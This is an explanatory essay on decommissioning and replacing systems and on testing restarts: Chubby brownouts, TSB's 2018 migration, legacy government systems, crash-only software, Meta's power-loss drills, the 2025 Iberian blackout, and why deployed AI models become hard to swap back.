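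Google instead keeps Chubby's availability at or slightly above its target. If genuine failures have not used up the permitted downtime in a quarter, engineers take Chubby down on purpose. Bernstein's *Why Google Crashes their own Service* illustrates this with an invented target of 99.995%, which allows about six and a half minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If Chubby had been available 99.9999% of the time, it would have been down for only eight seconds, and engineers could switch it off for more than six minutes and still meet the target.

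An engineer who has made a service depend too heavily on Chubby therefore finds out within months, when few other services have been built on top of the mistake and the engineer probably still remembers the code. Google doesn't say how many outages this has prevented, so the case for it rests mainly on the reasoning, which seems sound. According to notes by the blogger l2dy, the chapter also suggests milder measures, in which the owner of a service slows down or refuses some requests, or designs the service to be no faster when it has little to do.

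Software engineers also call a deliberate interruption of this kind a *brownout*. In *brownouts reveal system boundaries*, written the day after a Cloudflare outage, jyn describes how the outage revealed an unknown dependency: the time-tracking tool at jyn's company stopped working because its supplier relied on Cloudflare. jyn notes that Google deliberately interrupts only internal services, since outside customers would leave, and proposes requiring every internet provider to be down for at least 24 hours a year. Applying the rule to everyone would remove the risk of losing customers for complying, but it would be dangerous to introduce before hospitals and similar services had a backup. For hospitals, jyn suggests something as simple as a printed copy of each patient's record by the bed.

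A program that can tolerate a six-minute Chubby outage may still need Chubby in the long run, so an owner who wants to remove a service has to do more than confirm that programs survive a short outage.

### A procedure for removing a service

Suppose the university has bought a new booking service and wants to remove the old one.

1. *Measure who calls it.* The team logs every call for a month, with the name of the program that made it. This finds the active callers, such as the screens and the rota. It misses the exam office's program, which books every large hall once a year in May, and it cannot identify callers that share a login. Nor do the numbers show importance, because one call a night may be the one that unlocks the buildings. The team should also search source code and lists of scheduled jobs, and ask each department what it does only at certain times of year.

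2. *Announce the removal.* The notice gives a date and says exactly what will stop. It brings in people who know of uses that the logs don't show. It doesn't reach programs whose authors have left, and some people who read it will do nothing because the date is months away.

3. *Offer a replacement and move the callers.* Each move can uncover behaviour that the new service lacks, such as the order of the list. It uncovers nothing about callers the team hasn't found. Some programs will also use the new service but still ask the old one when they get no answer, so the team should check that calls from each moved program really fall to zero.

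4. *Switch the old service off briefly.* The team picks ten minutes on a weekday morning, with people ready to switch it back on. Callers get an error message that names the replacement. Programs that need an immediate answer fail where everyone can see them. Programs that try again later, or that saved yesterday's list, carry on as if nothing had happened.

5. *Widen the interruptions.* An hour, a night, a weekend and the last day of the month each catch different callers. Saved copies run out and nightly jobs fail. The exam office's program still shows no sign of trouble. People may also get through a day by putting work off, which they can't do indefinitely. The longer the interruption, the more postponed work arrives afterwards, so the team may have to let callers back in gradually.

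6. *Remove it.* The team turns the service off with no plan to turn it on again but keeps the program and its data. This reveals anything that used the same machine without using the booking service, such as a shared folder. It doesn't reveal programs that are not due to run for some time.

7. *Keep a way back for a stated period.* Thirteen months would cover every yearly job. During that time someone must be able to restart the old service, and the team should prove this at least once. The period will miss anything rarer, such as an inspection every five years. The old data also goes out of date as people make bookings in the new service, so the team must either copy them back or accept that the old service will return without them.

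The university can avoid waiting for May by asking the exam office to run its program early, on test data, while the old service is off. This works for every rare job the team knows about, but the waiting period is still needed to find the ones it doesn't.

### Replacing a system gradually or all at once

The university could move one building at a time. A small program in front of both services would send each request to the one that held that building's bookings. If the first move went badly, the team could reverse it while the rest of the university carried on. The team would also learn from each move before making the next. This is the strongest argument for gradual replacement, because nobody knows in advance everything that callers rely on.

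But a search for any free room would now have to check both services. Everything else would come to depend on the small program, which might have to reproduce the old service's oddities for years. The medical school, with its special rules, would probably be the last to move and might never do so. If the money ran out before then, the university would be left with two booking services and a connecting program, which is worse than having either service alone.

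Replacing everything at once avoids this. It suits a system whose parts are hard to separate and whose users can manage without it for a weekend. It also lets the team correct an error like the summer hour, where all the callers have to change together. However, any mistake the team missed will affect everyone at once, so this approach depends on thorough testing at full scale and on being able to return to the old system.

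### TSB's migration of April 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's computer platform under a contract that allowed this until 2024. TSB could leave earlier by having another company run a copy of the platform or by migrating to a different one. An outside assessment in December 2014 recommended the copy. Three months later the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB, expecting to save about £160 million a year by moving it to Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built a British version of Proteo.

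The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how they treat customers, investigated the result. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the migration as mostly a single event. TSB moved some functions in advance, including cash machines and the mobile app, and then nearly everything else over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. It did not move customers in groups because staging was expensive and technically hard with two providers involved, and because TSB believed that Lloyds was resistant to it. If TSB had moved one product at a time, customers could not have seen all their accounts in one place.

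TSB (2019) says it carried out the migration "in stages", but this applies only to the functions, not the customers. According to Computer Weekly, an independent review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May criticised the bank for choosing a "big bang" without fully understanding the risks.

The data arrived intact, but many customers could not reach it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes how people who could not use online banking overloaded the phone lines and then queued in branches, whose systems were running slowly. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. TSB received 225,492 complaints in the following year and did not return to normal until 10 December, more than seven months after the switch. It paid £32.7 million in redress and £48.65 million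 in fines.

TSB lost the ability to return to the old platform in two steps. The first came before the migration weekend, on 10 April, when the board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that TSB was leaving by migration. With that notice, TSB gave up any long-term use of Lloyds's platform, as well as the carve-out, which it could otherwise have kept open until 31 March 2019. The second step was the migration itself. After the data had moved, there was only a very short time to stop the old platform from being disabled, and the PRA concludes that going back was "essentially impossible". Even if the platform had still been running, someone would have had to copy every new payment back to it.

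The board had seen the danger more than two years earlier. In its December 2015 minutes, it warned against giving up the carve-out and then finding the migration unworkable, "leaving the bank in a position without an IT infrastructure."

TSB's main protection was therefore testing. The new platform ran in two data centres at once, so either could take over from the other. TSB had planned to test both together under load, but in the weeks before the migration it agreed to test only one. The IT staff considered this a purely technical decision and did not refer it to the bank's senior committees. After the switch, differences between the two centres caused many of the online failures. The FCA thinks the original test would probably have found the problem, while the PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of it.

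Slaughter and May concluded, in a passage quoted by Tech Monitor, that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. TSB replies that the evidence its board saw indicated readiness. Both may be right, because some of that evidence was weak. SABIS's letter vouching for the platform was partly about work it still expected to finish, and the last test report arrived the afternoon before the board met.

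If TSB had moved its customers in growing groups, fewer of them would have been locked out when the problem with the data centres appeared, and the phone lines and branches might have coped. A first group of a few thousand customers might not have revealed the problem, since a pilot with more than 1,600 employees and nine successful dress rehearsals had not. TSB had also planned for a much smaller failure. In its practice exercises, it assumed that staff would fix any problem within a few days, and its written instructions covered only the first 48 hours.

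The weekend switch might have been defensible if Lloyds had agreed to keep the old platform ready for a few weeks, or if TSB had tested the new one as planned. Neither happened, so TSB was relying on having found every serious fault in advance.

### Old government systems and the case for leaving them alone

After a failure like TSB's, the owner of an old system may well decide to keep it. The system works, and staff know how to work around its faults. A replacement will bring new faults and may never be finished. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, contains plenty of evidence for this view. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. Elsewhere,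 24 modernization projects with money from a special federal fund were expected to save a total of $756 million but had saved $14.8 million when GAO checked in 2023.

GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernize, and picked the 11 worst of the 69 they named. These 11 are about 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. GAO chose them because they were in bad condition, so they aren't typical of government systems.

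| What the system does | Age in years | Age of its oldest hardware | Planned completion of its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 | 2 years | No plan |
| Processes taxes | 59 | 1 year | Milestones incomplete |
| Supports clinical and patient administration | 55 | 1 year | End of fiscal year 2035 |
| Supports radiation monitoring | 51 | 16 years | December 2028 |
| Helps operate dams and power plants | 23 | 23 years | August 2027 |

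Agencies have been able to replace hardware every few years without changing the software, so the oldest systems in the table run on some of the newest machines. The youngest of the five systems has the oldest equipment, and the equipment's manufacturers no longer support any of it.

By Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning, keeping such a system is a mistake only if replacing it would be worth the cost. But the risks of keeping it can grow unnoticed. Seven of the 11 systems have known security weaknesses that the agencies cannot fix without modernizing. One agency has disconnected its system from every network, a sensible precaution that would not work for a system other programs need to reach. Old systems can also become impossible to repair. At the Federal Aviation Administration, 105 of 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable or might become so, partly because of missing spare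 parts. The agency's replacement projects take more than 12 years on average once planned, which GAO blames partly on a failure to divide them into manageable pieces. An owner who waits until the old system is failing may therefore start replacing it a decade too late.

The fourth attempt at Veterans Affairs is better evidence for replacing a system gradually than for keeping the old one. The department installed the new system at five medical centres, then stopped in April 2023 because clinicians and veterans said it was not meeting expectations. Most of the trouble was limited to those five centres. The department resumed at a sixth site in 2024 and has planned more. Staff at the first five are still generally dissatisfied, so going slowly has not made the system good, but it did give the department time to improve it before more hospitals had to use it.

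Deciding to remove a system doesn't guarantee that it will be removed. At the end of 2023, the US tax authority had chosen 107 old systems to retire but had no specific plan for shutting down 105 of them. Of the 11 systems that the US Government Accountability Office examined, only three had a plan that fully explained what would happen to the old system once the new one was working. Delay cost the Department of Education an estimated $26.5 million or more, because it had to run one old system for longer than intended.

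Leaving a system alone can be the right decision, but for it to be a decision at all, the owner needs to be able to start the system from nothing and to estimate every year or so what replacing it would cost.

### Losing the people who know the system

Eight of the 11 systems GAO examined use old programming languages such as COBOL, which fewer and fewer people know. Agencies struggle to hire programmers who know them and may have to pay extra. An outside COBOL programmer can learn what the code does, but often only a few employees know why it does it, and nobody has written the reasons down. At the university, a newcomer could see that the booking service sorts its lists but not that the corridor screens depend on the sorting. Once the last person who knows this retires, removing the sorting becomes riskier, even though the code hasn't changed.

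New systems can have the same problem. TSB did not insist on design documents for the infrastructure of its new platform. It accepted records of how SABIS had configured the infrastructure instead, then decided it did not need all of those. The FCA says this made testing more important and risked slowing the response when things went wrong. The PRA warns banks against relying on one person for the expertise such a project needs.

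An organisation can test for dependence on one person with something like a brownout. Banks are supposed to keep employees in sensitive positions away from work for at least two consecutive weeks, as jyn mentions, because most frauds need the culprit to be there all the time. Such an absence also shows which jobs only one person can do. While the expert is away and can't be phoned, a colleague should restart a test copy of the system, make a small change and undo it. On returning, the expert should write down whatever the colleague had to guess. Two weeks will miss yearly jobs, as a two-week brownout of a service would, so the colleague should do those the next time they come up, with the expert watching.

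The best time to do this is before announcing a replacement. People who expect to lose their jobs along with the old system may leave early, and the project will need them until the old system is off.

### How to tell whether a replacement has copied the old constraints

The safest way to check a new system is to give it the same inputs as the old one and compare the results. But a new system that passes this test perfectly has copied every oddity of the old one, including the summer hour. The organisation will have paid for a replacement that keeps the constraints it wanted to escape. This is a particular risk when programmers translate old code line by line into a modern language. Such a translation can be a reasonable first step, since more people will be able to read the result, as long as everyone understands that more work must follow.

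A good replacement project should have a list of intended differences from the current system. If the list is empty, or the specification is full of phrases like "as in the current system", the team has probably not asked which rules anyone still needs. For each odd rule, somebody should be able to name the law, person or program that requires it. If nobody can, the team can drop the rule in a test version and see what fails, though this test, like any other, can miss jobs that rarely run.

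Limits on time and size are good places to look for features of the old system that may not be worth copying. The US tax authority's system for individual taxpayers can't give staff an up-to-the-minute view of an account. If its replacement used a modern language and new machines but still couldn't do this, one of the main reasons for replacing the old system would remain. In the university's case, a new service that refreshes its lists every ten minutes copies a workaround for a problem that the new database may not have.

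The team has to copy some of the old behaviour for a while, because callers can't all change on the same day. It can put that behaviour in a separate layer that translates between old callers and the new system, and remove the layer when the last caller has moved. One team can later delete the wrong summer times if they are in that layer, whereas storing them in the new database would force every future program to subtract an hour as well.

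A replacement can also bring constraints from the setting it was built for. Proteo had worked for years in Spain, but Sabadell's business there differed significantly from TSB's, and the British version had to be altered a great deal. It is better to judge a replacement by what its users need now, since matching either the old system or the new supplier's usual product can leave them working around rules that were never meant for them.

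## Testing shutdown and restart before they are needed

A list of start-up dependencies, a restart procedure and a rollback plan are only predictions until somebody tries them. A successful test also becomes a less reliable guide over time, because people keep changing the system.

### Why an untested restart decays

Suppose engineers successfully start a system from nothing, then go back to their normal work. Each week's changes have a 0.5% chance, independently of other weeks, of adding a fault that would block the next cold start, such as a circular dependency. After *n* weeks, the chance that nobody has added such a fault is 0.995ⁿ.

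| Time between full restarts | Chance that somebody has added a blocking fault by the end | Chance that an outage at a random moment meets one |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 6% | 3% |
| 1 year | 23% | 12% |
| 5 years | 73% | 44% |

The last column assumes that each restart finds every fault and that the team repairs them all. Its values are lower because an outage at a random moment comes, on average, halfway between two restarts.

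For illustration, if each week carried a 0.1% chance of introducing a fault that blocks a restart, the chance of having at least one after five years would be 23%. At 1% a week, it would be 93%. Few operators know which rate is closer to their own, and they can't find out without restarting.

The other assumptions can fail too. A growing company makes more changes each week, so the risk rises. Somebody may remove a fault by accident when deleting old code. Faults can also arrive together, as when one update to a shared library stops forty services from restarting in the same week. For the same average number of faults, this clustering makes a system with no faults more likely, but a restart that fails will fail in many places. A test may also miss faults that appear only under full load, and those accumulate from one test to the next.

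### From a single process to a large live site

A team can work up to a full restart in stages, beginning with the cheapest.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one process | Lost data, faulty recovery code | Anything the rest of the system supplied during the restart |
| Start one service on empty machines | Start-up dependencies nobody had listed | Loops through services that the test assumed were working |
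| Start a copy of the whole system | Loops between services, missing passwords and instructions | Differences between the copy and the original |
| Cut off a small live site | Problems with real equipment, data and settings | Delays that grow with size |
| Cut off a large live site | Overload and slow recovery at full size | Failures that affect every site at once |

The first test takes seconds, and a team can run it with every release. Meta's BellJar runs the second automatically. A full copy needs nearly as many machines as the original, at least for a few days, and the last two tests put customers at risk. It makes sense to run the simpler tests often and the more demanding or risky ones seldom, and only after the simpler ones have passed. Otherwise a team may cut the power to a data centre and learn only that a password was missing, which a simpler test could have shown.

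The first two tests could miss the circular dependency between the small shop's name service and its orchestrator, but the third would reveal it because nothing would start.

### Crash-only software and microreboots

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposed making the first of these tests part of ordinary operation. Most programs can stop either through a clean shutdown, in which they save their work and close their files before exiting, or through a crash, in which they stop without doing so. Programmers have to write code to recover from crashes in any case, but it is often unreliable because it seldom runs and the conditions it has to handle are hard to reproduce.

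The only way to stop a *crash-only* program is to kill it from outside. This works even when the program has frozen, because it uses none of the program's own code. The program always starts by running its recovery code, so every start tests that code.

Stopping abruptly can even save time. Candea and Fox timed three systems and lost no important data in any of them.

| System | Clean restart | Restart after a crash |
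|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8, a version of Linux | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |
| JBoss, which runs business applications | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |

They call this a casual comparison. It shows that a clean shutdown isn't always the faster choice, but not how often that is true.

Programs have clean shutdowns mostly for speed. A file system, for example, runs faster if it keeps recent changes in memory and writes them to disk later, but a crash before then loses them. A crash-only program gives up some of this speed. It keeps all important state in specialised stores, such as databases, which must also be crash-only. Many databases lose nothing in a crash but recover slowly. Other programs also have to cope with an interruption, usually by waiting and resending their requests, so most requests must be safe to repeat. Too many requests can overload a component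 while it is recovering.

*Microreboot*, by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, applied the idea to parts of a single program. They built an auction website from small components that the server could restart separately, and sent it requests from 500 simulated customers.

| What they restarted | Average time |
|---|---|
| One component | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |
| A group of five components that depend on each other | 0.8 seconds |
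| The whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process that runs the application | 19.1 seconds |

In one experiment, researchers introduced three faults, ten minutes apart. Repairing them by restarting the whole server process caused 11,752 requests to fail, compared with 233 when they used microreboots, which restart only the affected components. The site was unavailable while the process restarted, and more requests failed afterwards because the restart had erased the record of who was logged in. During a microreboot, customers could keep using the other parts of the site.

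This comes to an average of 3,917 failed requests per repair with a process restart and 78 with a microreboot. About fifty needless microreboots would do as much harm as one process restart, so the software can reasonably try one whenever it detects a possible fault. If the microreboot doesn't help, the software restarts larger and larger parts of the system, and finally calls a person.

Some faults needed more than a microreboot. A memory leak outside the application required a restart of the server process or the operating system, and a damaged database table needed repair. In several cases, the site resumed serving customers, but someone still had to correct wrong data by hand. Candea and colleagues had found no systematic study of the faults that occur in such systems, so they chose theirs on advice from people in the industry. Companies also would not share real applications with them.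 The 98% reduction in failed requests therefore comes from tests of three chosen faults on one laboratory website.

Neither technique tests a cold start, because each part restarts while the others are running. Crash-only components are much better prepared for a power cut than ordinary ones, but they can still get stuck waiting for each other when the power returns.

### Meta's power cuts

In June 2026 Meta described an exercise called *Instantaneous PowerLoss Storm*, which cuts power without warning to a whole region, a group of data centres that share power and network connections. Meta had long prepared for losing part of a data centre, but a typical region is 50 to 60 times as large as such a part. When the power returns, millions of services have to start at once and find each other.

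Meta's engineers introduced these tests gradually. They first tested self-contained problems, such as start-up dependencies, in new regions that were not yet in use, and ran tests in "shadow" regions that replicate real ones. Next they cut the power to the newest production regions, which were also the smallest. Finally, they switched off large production regions that ran critical storage, AI and data-analysis work.

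Meta begins the exercise by deliberately causing a fault in a region's power supply, without taking precautions beforehand. Staff then wait about as long as they usually take to respond to a real incident before they "drain" the region, which means telling Meta's global systems to stop using it. This delay makes the test much more informative, because nobody would be ready to act in the first second of a real power cut.

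Meta decided in advance which losses it could tolerate. It would not accept lost data in storage or databases, permanent damage to the buildings' equipment, or lasting effects outside the region. It would accept brief errors, a limited number of failed racks, and a period when other systems had slightly outdated information about which services were available. Batteries give the racks time to save what is in memory. Meta thinks it could build complete protection, but doing so would take effort away from other work and could add mechanisms that go off by mistake on a normal day. Setting limits beforehand also keeps a team from calling whatever happens a success.

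Meta's shutdown signal stopped the services that sent it. Meta could have kept a list of services to exempt, but it considered letting the control plane ignore the signal simpler and easier to sustain. Someone would have had to update the list for every new service, so it would have gone out of date, as an untested restart procedure does.

The exercises so far have mostly tested storage and databases. Meta is still working towards running them in regions that carry live client traffic, which may be harder because returning customers and their retries are a common cause of overload. Meta's account is good evidence that an operator can cut the power to a large region and bring it back, but Meta gives no figures for how long the regions took to recover or how much failed in them.

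### Disaster exercises and chaos engineering

Google runs company-wide disaster exercises in which staff must respond to the loss of a data centre or an office as if it were real. These exercises test people and instructions as well as machines. Staff may discover, for instance, that the only person allowed to approve an emergency purchase works in the office supposedly destroyed.

Netflix wrote a program that shuts down randomly chosen machines during working hours, so its programmers had to write services that keep working when a machine shuts down. *Chaos engineering* grew out of this practice. Engineers predict how a running system will respond to a failure, cause that failure on a small scale and compare the result with the prediction. They stop if customers suffer more than expected. Google's planned outages of Chubby are similar, although their main purpose is to discourage new dependencies.

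Most of the evidence that such tests reduce outages consists of claims by the companies that run them. Facebook said its drills helped it recover from its 2021 outage, but they had never covered the loss of its backbone network. TSB's dress rehearsals missed the differences between its data centres. These cases suggest that rehearsals help with the problems they cover but may do little for others.

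Better evidence is hard to get. Companies that run such exercises tend to have more money and engineers than those that don't, and the outages that exercises prevent leave no incident reports. Counting the faults an exercise finds would overstate its benefit, because some of them would never have mattered. A company with several hundred services could learn more by choosing half of them at random for exercises and comparing the number and length of outages in the two halves over the next few years. The comparison would be imperfect, since services in one half depend on services in the other and engineers share what they learn, but it would be more convincing than testimonials.

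Chaos experiments have the same limitation as microreboots. They usually remove one part of a running system, so a company can do well in them without knowing whether the whole system could restart after a complete shutdown.

### How a power grid starts from nothing

Power grids also have a circular dependency. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid, which can't supply it after a total blackout.

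A *black start* restores a power grid using the few stations that can start without an outside supply. Operators first start one of these stations and connect it to a small area, forming an electrical *island*. They then reconnect customers a few at a time, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. If they add too much at once, the frequency and voltage swing and the island can collapse. As the islands grow, operators synchronise them and join them together. If a neighbouring grid still has power, they can also restore power inwards from the border, which is easier.

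The process resembles a careful software restart. The islands are like the cells into which AWS divided the S3 index, and reconnecting customers in steps is like staged admission.

Rules in the European Union and the United States require power stations that provide black starts to test this ability at least once every three years. But no one can cut power to a whole country to test the complete plan, so operators test individual stations and small sections of the network, and rely on simulations and staff training for the rest. Meta can go further because its other regions can take over the work.

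### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal needed such a restart in 2025. At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April, the mainland grids of both countries collapsed after a rapid rise in voltage made power stations disconnect one after another. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), more than 50 million people lost electricity. The rest of Europe was almost unaffected, apart from a small area of France near the border.

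Portugal turned to two power stations with black-start contracts, a gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro and a plant at Castelo de Bode. In *28 April 2025* (2025), a statement issued that day, the Portuguese grid operator REN described the Tapada do Outeiro plant as restoring power "very carefully" around Porto. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that operators first added customers in steps of about 5 megawatts, then 10 and then 30. Adding them too fast could cause further collapses, and some did occur.

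Reports from these sources, from the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica (2025) and from the Polish electrical engineers' association SEP give the following timetable.

| Spanish time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 p.m. | Both grids collapse |
| 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. | Portugal's two black-start islands form |
| 6:36 p.m. | A line from Spain reconnects Portugal to the continental grid |
| 10:00 p.m. | Spain has power at 421 of 680 substations and meets 43% of demand |
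| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's grid is fully restored |
| 4:00 a.m. | All substations on Spain's transmission grid have power |
| 7:00 a.m. | Spain meets 99.95% of demand |

The two Portuguese stations existed partly for this situation, yet forming the first island took more than three and a half hours. If a recovery plan lists a black-start unit but not how long it needs, recovery can take hours longer than planners expect.

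ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the official investigation. ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two people from companies the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

According to Power Magazine's account of that report, several parts of the restart failed. In Spain, attempts to build islands from local power stations failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units were hard to start. Voice communication failed at power stations and local network companies, although the transmission operators' systems kept working. Operators also had trouble keeping islands stable because they could not monitor or control much of the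 small-scale renewable generation.

Solar panels that reconnect automatically when a line has power can destabilize a fragile island of restored grid, much as clients that retry automatically can overload a recovering database. In both cases, the equipment belongs to thousands of different people and behaves in a way that suits normal operation, and whoever is managing the restart cannot turn it off. The expert panel therefore wants clear rules for reconnecting solar power after a blackout.

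heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that people regarded the recovery as a masterstroke, given the scale of the outage. This is fair as a judgement of the result. But France and Morocco still had power and could supply Spain from its borders. If the blackout had spread to both, Spain would have had to rely on the method that failed in six areas. The recovery shows that the operators could restart their grids with help, and is much weaker evidence that they could have done so alone. A software company that has restored one region with help from the others is in the same position.

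The panel recommends realistic tests of black starts and of running an island, with different types of generation and load. It also recommends that transmission operators, local network companies and major grid users train together at least every three years. Grid operators and key power stations should have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks, because an emergency network can fail along with the normal one, as Facebook's did.

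Reports differ on how often the tests should happen. Power Magazine describes mandatory tests every three years, while T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) gives "preferably every 3 years or after a major event". Digital Substation gives every three years or after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. This last version fits the decay calculation best, since a restart procedure goes out of date through changes to the system rather than the passing of time. The panel calls its recommendations "voluntary in nature" and has no power to check whether anyone follows them.

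### Measures worth keeping

An operator can keep track of the ability to restart with three figures.

The first is the *age of the last full restart*, meaning the time since every part of the system last started from nothing together. Replacing every machine one at a time doesn't count. The operator should also record how many changes people have made since then and how much the system has grown. Before the 2017 outage, the age for the S3 index in AWS's larger regions would have been "many years", and AWS could have seen that without testing anything.

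The second is the *measured recovery time*, which the operator compares with the time it promised customers, managers or a regulator. The clock should start when the system fails and stop when customers are getting answers in time to use them. If it starts when engineers begin work, it leaves out the time they need to notice the failure, get access and agree on what to do. In October 2025, AWS spent nearly two hours finding a fix for its lease manager because it had no recovery procedure.

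The third is the *number of manual steps*, meaning everything a person had to type, fetch, approve or decide. Steps missing from the instructions and steps that only one person knew how to do should each be counted separately.

Suppose the small shop has promised to be back within four hours of any failure and has tested a full restart twice.

| | First test | Second test, a year later |
|---|---|---|
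| Measured recovery time | 2 h 40 min | 3 h 50 min |
| Manual steps | 31 | 18 |
| Steps missing from the instructions | 9 | 2 |
| Orders in the database | 1.1 million | 2.4 million |

The shop kept its promise both times, and its staff have clearly improved the procedure. But the restart took 70 minutes longer the second time, probably because the database had more than doubled in size. If sales keep growing, the shop will break its promise next year. The staff would have missed this if they had recorded only that both tests passed.

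People can also improve such figures without improving the restart. A team can reduce the number of manual steps by putting them into one script that nobody else understands. It can shorten the recovery time by holding the test when its best engineers are at their desks. A team can guard against this by having someone who did not write the instructions carry out the restart while their author watches in silence.

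### The case against testing on live systems

A test on a live system can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Twitter's metastable failure, for example, began with a test at peak load. Testing a cold start is especially risky because once the power is off, the only way to restore service is to complete the restart. The people who lose service during a test usually haven't agreed to take part.

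For a company with a single site, arithmetic supports the objection. If we use the earlier figure of 0.5% a week and assume that a blocked cold start takes ten hours to repair, a company that restarts its live system once a year has a 23% chance of meeting a blocking fault each time, or an average of 2.3 hours of unplanned downtime a year. If a real failure would stop the whole system once every ten years, then even if every such failure met a blocking fault, the repairs would average only one hour a year, so the annual test would cause more downtime than it could prevent.

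The result changes if the company can find the fault where it does less harm. In a copy of the system, a ten-hour repair doesn't affect customers. With two live sites, one can serve customers while engineers restart the other, provided it has enough capacity and doesn't depend on the site they have switched off. Meta's sequence works the same way, because each stage removes faults that would have done more harm at the next.

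Some faults will still appear only on a large live site, where the equipment, data and load are all real. An operator who never tests there will first meet these faults in a real outage, possibly at the busiest hour and with a second site also down. A service with several sites, such as a large website, therefore has good reason to run a live test once the other tests are done. A hospital with only one patient record system would do better to spend the money on an accurate copy of it and on practising with paper records, because a failed restart of the live system could hurt someone.

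A small company can get most of the benefit by renting machines for a weekend and starting a complete copy of its system from its backups. This also shows whether the backups work. The company should block the copy's connections to outside systems before starting it, or the copy may charge customers' cards.

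## How deployed AI models become hard to replace

Training a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces a file of *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Using the model doesn't change this file, so a company that has kept it, along with the software and machines to run it, can bring back last year's model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually have no copy of the weights, so their requests fail once the provider shuts the model down.

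Restoring the file doesn't restore what people had built around the old model, which they may since have changed to suit a newer one.

### What comes back with an earlier model

Suppose the small shop starts using a language model, A, to answer customers' emails. The shop writes a *prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with each email. It also gives the model *tools*, which are programs for looking up orders and issuing refunds. These make it an *agent*, a model that can act as well as write. The model keeps notes on regular customers. The shop *fine-tunes* it (trains it a little further) on 2,000 good replies. A scoring program rates each reply out of 10, and those that score at least 8 go out without a human check. The shop's insurer approves all this, and three of the four people who used to answer emails move to other jobs.

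A year later the shop switches to a newer model, B, and adjusts everything to suit it. After six months it wants A back.

| What has grown around the model | Its condition when A returns | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Written for B | The old prompt |
| Tools | Expect requests in B's format | The old settings, or tools that accept both formats |
| Fine-tuned version of A | Intact, but six months out of date | The saved copy and perhaps more training |
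| Passing score | Set for B's replies | The old score, checked on recent emails |
| Notes on customers | Partly written by B | A test of how well A uses them |
| Insurer's approval | Covers B | A new decision |
| Staff | Out of practice | Time to relearn the work |

The prompt, tool settings, passing score and fine-tuned version are all files. If the shop saved them together and labelled them with the model they belong to, it can restore them in minutes. It can't simply restore the old notes, because B's notes contain six months of promises to customers. An old program has the same difficulty with records in a new format, so the shop may pass the point of no return when B writes its first note. Dealing with the insurer and the staff will probably take longer than restoring any of the software.

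### Entanglement, undeclared users and feedback loops

In 2015, long before ChatGPT, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this kind of growth in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They warned that quick successes with machine learning often lead to huge maintenance costs. The paper covered prediction systems, but three of the problems it listed also affect the shop.

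*Entanglement* means that the system's inputs aren't independent, so changing one can affect anything the system does. If the shop adds a sentence to the prompt to make replies warmer, the model may also promise more refunds. A programmer can't find the part of the weights that handles refunds and check that the new sentence doesn't affect it.

*Undeclared consumers* are people or programs that use a system's output without its owner knowing. Suppose the model labels each email by subject, and the warehouse manager starts choosing packaging by the number of emails labelled "damaged". Model B applies that label more readily, so the warehouse buys thicker boxes for goods that weren't breaking. This is Hyrum's law applied to a model's judgements. The email team doesn't check for the problem because it doesn't know the warehouse uses the labels.

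In a *hidden feedback loop*, systems influence each other's future training data without any explicit connection. The shop changes its packaging in response to the labels, the new packaging changes what customers complain about, and the shop fine-tunes the next version on those complaints. By then, going back to model A would not bring back the emails it used to receive.

### How much changes when the model does

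To look for such effects, Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved a program away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. The size of the change depended heavily on what programmers had built.

| Type of program | Median lines of code added |
|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the answer | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 63 |
| Searches documents and gives the model the results | 155 |
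| Uses a fine-tuned model | 693 |

Fine-tuned programs need the most work because tuning done on the old weights can't be used with a new base model. The table comes from an automatic search that also picked up some irrelevant changes. In a sample checked by hand, the median was 7 lines for programs that only use a prompt and between 224 and 411 for the other types, so the gap between simple and complicated programs is real even if the table's exact figures are wrong.

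An estimated 82% of the changes came after the old model had shut down. Not all of these programs were broken at the time, since only 40% of the late changes in the checked sample were repairs to a product in use. Late changes were much less common with longer notice. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Some failures went unnoticed, such as a program for identifying dog breeds that labeled every dog a golden retriever when its model was missing.

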